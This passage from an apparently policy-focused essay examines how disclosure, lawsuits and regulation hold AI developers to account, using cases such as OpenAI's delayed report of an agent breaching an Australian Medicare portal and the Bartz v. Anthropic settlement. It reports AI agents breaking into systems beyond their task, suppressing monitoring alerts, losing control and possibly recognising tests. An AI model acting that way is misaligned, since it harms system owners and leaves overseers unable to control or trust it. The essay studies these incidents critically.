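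The safety condition is much harder to grade. The agreement requires the foundation to give its Safety and Security Committee adequate staff and resources, but outsiders can't see the committee's workload or budget. The report card therefore uses indirect evidence, such as OpenAI's removal of the word "safety" from its mission statement and its closure of four safety teams. It gives two time frames for the closures, the period since the restructuring and "roughly two years", so some probably came before the agreement and can't have broken it.

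Documents obtained through discovery in a different lawsuit, Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman, provided some of the report card's best evidence. They showed that Altman, Greg Brockman and the board member Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras, a supplier with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the agreement. Evidence from one lawsuit can also reach other bodies with the power to act. A congressional committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings.

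### The email in the public inbox

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. A log of what happened next is available because a senator requested the government's emails and text messages, and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of them in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence:

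| Date | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 9 |

OpenAI sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency did not confirm the flaw until 15 September. It rated the breach "low" in impact and took the portal offline. A briefing for the minister said the breach had no regulatory implications. The people who first received the information evidently saw a website fault, while the prime minister later saw a foreign company's AI agent breaking into a government system.

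OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October and called the response "not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone. OpenAI has since promised to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025.

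The consequences so far are embarrassment, new promises from OpenAI, and government reviews. The government is considering whether the breach broke Australian law and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government is also considering a duty to report AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Such a duty could have shortened the 29 days but not the 54 before them, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach.

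Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The prime minister was right to complain about the delay, but the complaint depended on information OpenAI had volunteered.

### Why the copyright case cost more

The largest consequence in these cases was a $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The authors who sued used discovery to establish that Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025, the judge ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent library was not. A few months later, Anthropic agreed to the settlement, which came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works.

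Every step from disclosure to consequences was strong in this case. The authors could force Anthropic to hand over records, and anyone can understand a list of downloaded files. Copyright law provided a standard that Anthropic hadn't written. The authors could sue without waiting for a regulator, and the law allows up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. For half a million works, damages could reach $75 billion, so Anthropic had good reason to settle.

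Evidence about training data helped the authors in *Bartz* win a payment, but it may not do so in other cases. Discovery has also produced useful evidence for the Times in its case against OpenAI, but the court had not ruled on fair use by early November 2026. *Bartz* depended on how Anthropic got the books, which was easier to condemn than how it used them. The settlement also ended the case before a trial could make more of the evidence public.

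### Why explanations of internals play so little part

There seems to be no public case in which a regulator, court or major buyer based a decision on an explanation of a model's internal computation, though some such decisions may be confidential. None of the five cases above needed an attribution graph, a feature or a translated activation. Developers do use such explanations in their own work. Anthropic, for example, used them to trace wrong-language answers to faulty training examples.

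The most obvious reason is that these disputes are about conduct. California has to prove what OpenAI knew about its agents and what it did to contain them, and a graph of the agents' features would show neither. The complaint calls for "a clear understanding of how AI models operate and what went wrong", but the information it accuses OpenAI of withholding is about incidents.

Documents and outputs are also easier to argue about in court than explanations of a model's internals. A judge can read an email, and each side can rerun a prompt. An attribution graph depends on so many of the analyst's choices that an opponent could hire an expert to produce a different one. Before admitting expert evidence, American federal courts also consider whether the method has a known error rate, and most explanation tools don't have one for commercial models.

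Buyers have even less use for information about a model's internals. An employer can easily change the names on CVs and check whether the model's output changes, which tests the model on the task it will be used for.

Of these cases, the California suit comes closest to using evidence from explanation research. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites a report in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. He uses it as evidence of the risk OpenAI is running and does not ask the court to accept an explanation of any particular output.

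Evidence about a model's internals might matter more once a court has to choose a remedy. If a judge ordered OpenAI to stop its models from attacking other systems, the company would have to show that it had fixed them. Good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence if the models could recognise the tests. A reliable method for detecting this recognition would then be worth the effort of defending in court.

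### What disclosure costs developers

Developers' objections to disclosure are partly self-serving, but some of the harms they cite are real. xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, California's law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports the company's argument that its datasets are valuable because they aren't public. A competitor probably could learn something from an exact list of sources, filters and proportions. It would learn much less from the high-level summary that AB 2013 requires, and almost nothing from a statement that an agent had broken into a government website.

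Security is a better reason to delay publication. OpenAI's email described a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions without a password. If OpenAI had published this on 10 September, anyone could have tried it until the portal went offline five days later. That risk is a reason to tell the agency privately first, but OpenAI had known about the breach for about a month before doing so.

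Confidential disclosure to a regulator largely addresses both objections. The EU's AI Office can already demand technical documentation that competitors and attackers don't see. A regulator could also compare confidential reports from several companies, which competitors should not be allowed to do.

In the Australian case, the agency's head of information security responded to OpenAI's report by planning to seek an agreement that OpenAI wouldn't publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. He may have wanted time to secure the system, but a public body that has overlooked a break-in also has its own reasons to keep it quiet. The public learned how the agency had handled the report only because parliament obtained the messages. The regulator should therefore publish confidential reports by a set date, with a narrow exception for unfixed flaws.

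### When disclosure punishes candour

Confidential disclosure can still expose a company to legal action. OpenAI told the attorney general's office about more than 80 losses of control, and the office included the figure in a public complaint. Attorney General Bonta also cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably respond by advising the company to put less in writing.

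The problem is easiest to see from the position of a developer that cares only about cost. It will report an incident voluntarily if

D < q × S

where D is the expected cost of reporting, q is the probability that outsiders would find out anyway, and S is the cost if they find out after it has kept quiet. Suppose reporting would cost $10 million and there is a 10% chance of discovery. The developer will report only if getting caught would cost more than $100 million. With SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation as S, reporting a single incident would be worthwhile only if it cost less than $100,000. Real companies also care about their reputation and about doing the right thing, and OpenAI did report a breach that Australia might never have found. But a regulator shouldn't rely on that.

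A regulator can change each of these quantities. Inspections and protection for whistleblowers raise q, heavy penalties for concealment raise S, and leniency for prompt reports lowers D. American pilots, for example, can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation by promptly reporting it to a system run by NASA, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. A similar rule for AI might protect a developer that reports an agent's failed attempt to escape a test, but not one whose agents attacked a hospital, because a company could otherwise cause serious harm and avoid the consequences by confessing.

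SB 53 similarly gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini. OpenAI's promise of risk tiers gave him something specific to check, and a vaguer framework would have been safer for the company. Several developers have already weakened their pledges to pause. SB 53 probably isn't the main reason, but it gives them little incentive to write stronger ones. A legal minimum for the content of frameworks would remove some of the advantage of being vague.

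OpenAI also complains that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major developer has found. The complaint is fair regarding the figure of 80, which depends partly on how hard OpenAI looked. In October, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for incidents, and it had notified more than 100 organisations. At the Australian hearing, Anthropic said it had found no cases involving that country's government websites. This could mean that Anthropic's agents caused none or that it searched less thoroughly, since even a developer that never searched could truthfully say it had found no cases.

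A duty to report incidents would therefore do little unless it also required every large developer to search its records, using the same definition of an incident. Regulators could then compare the counts and treat a low one as good news rather than a possible sign that the developer had not looked properly. OpenAI has said it supports mandatory reporting, and since it has already paid for a search, it has an interest in making its competitors pay for one too.
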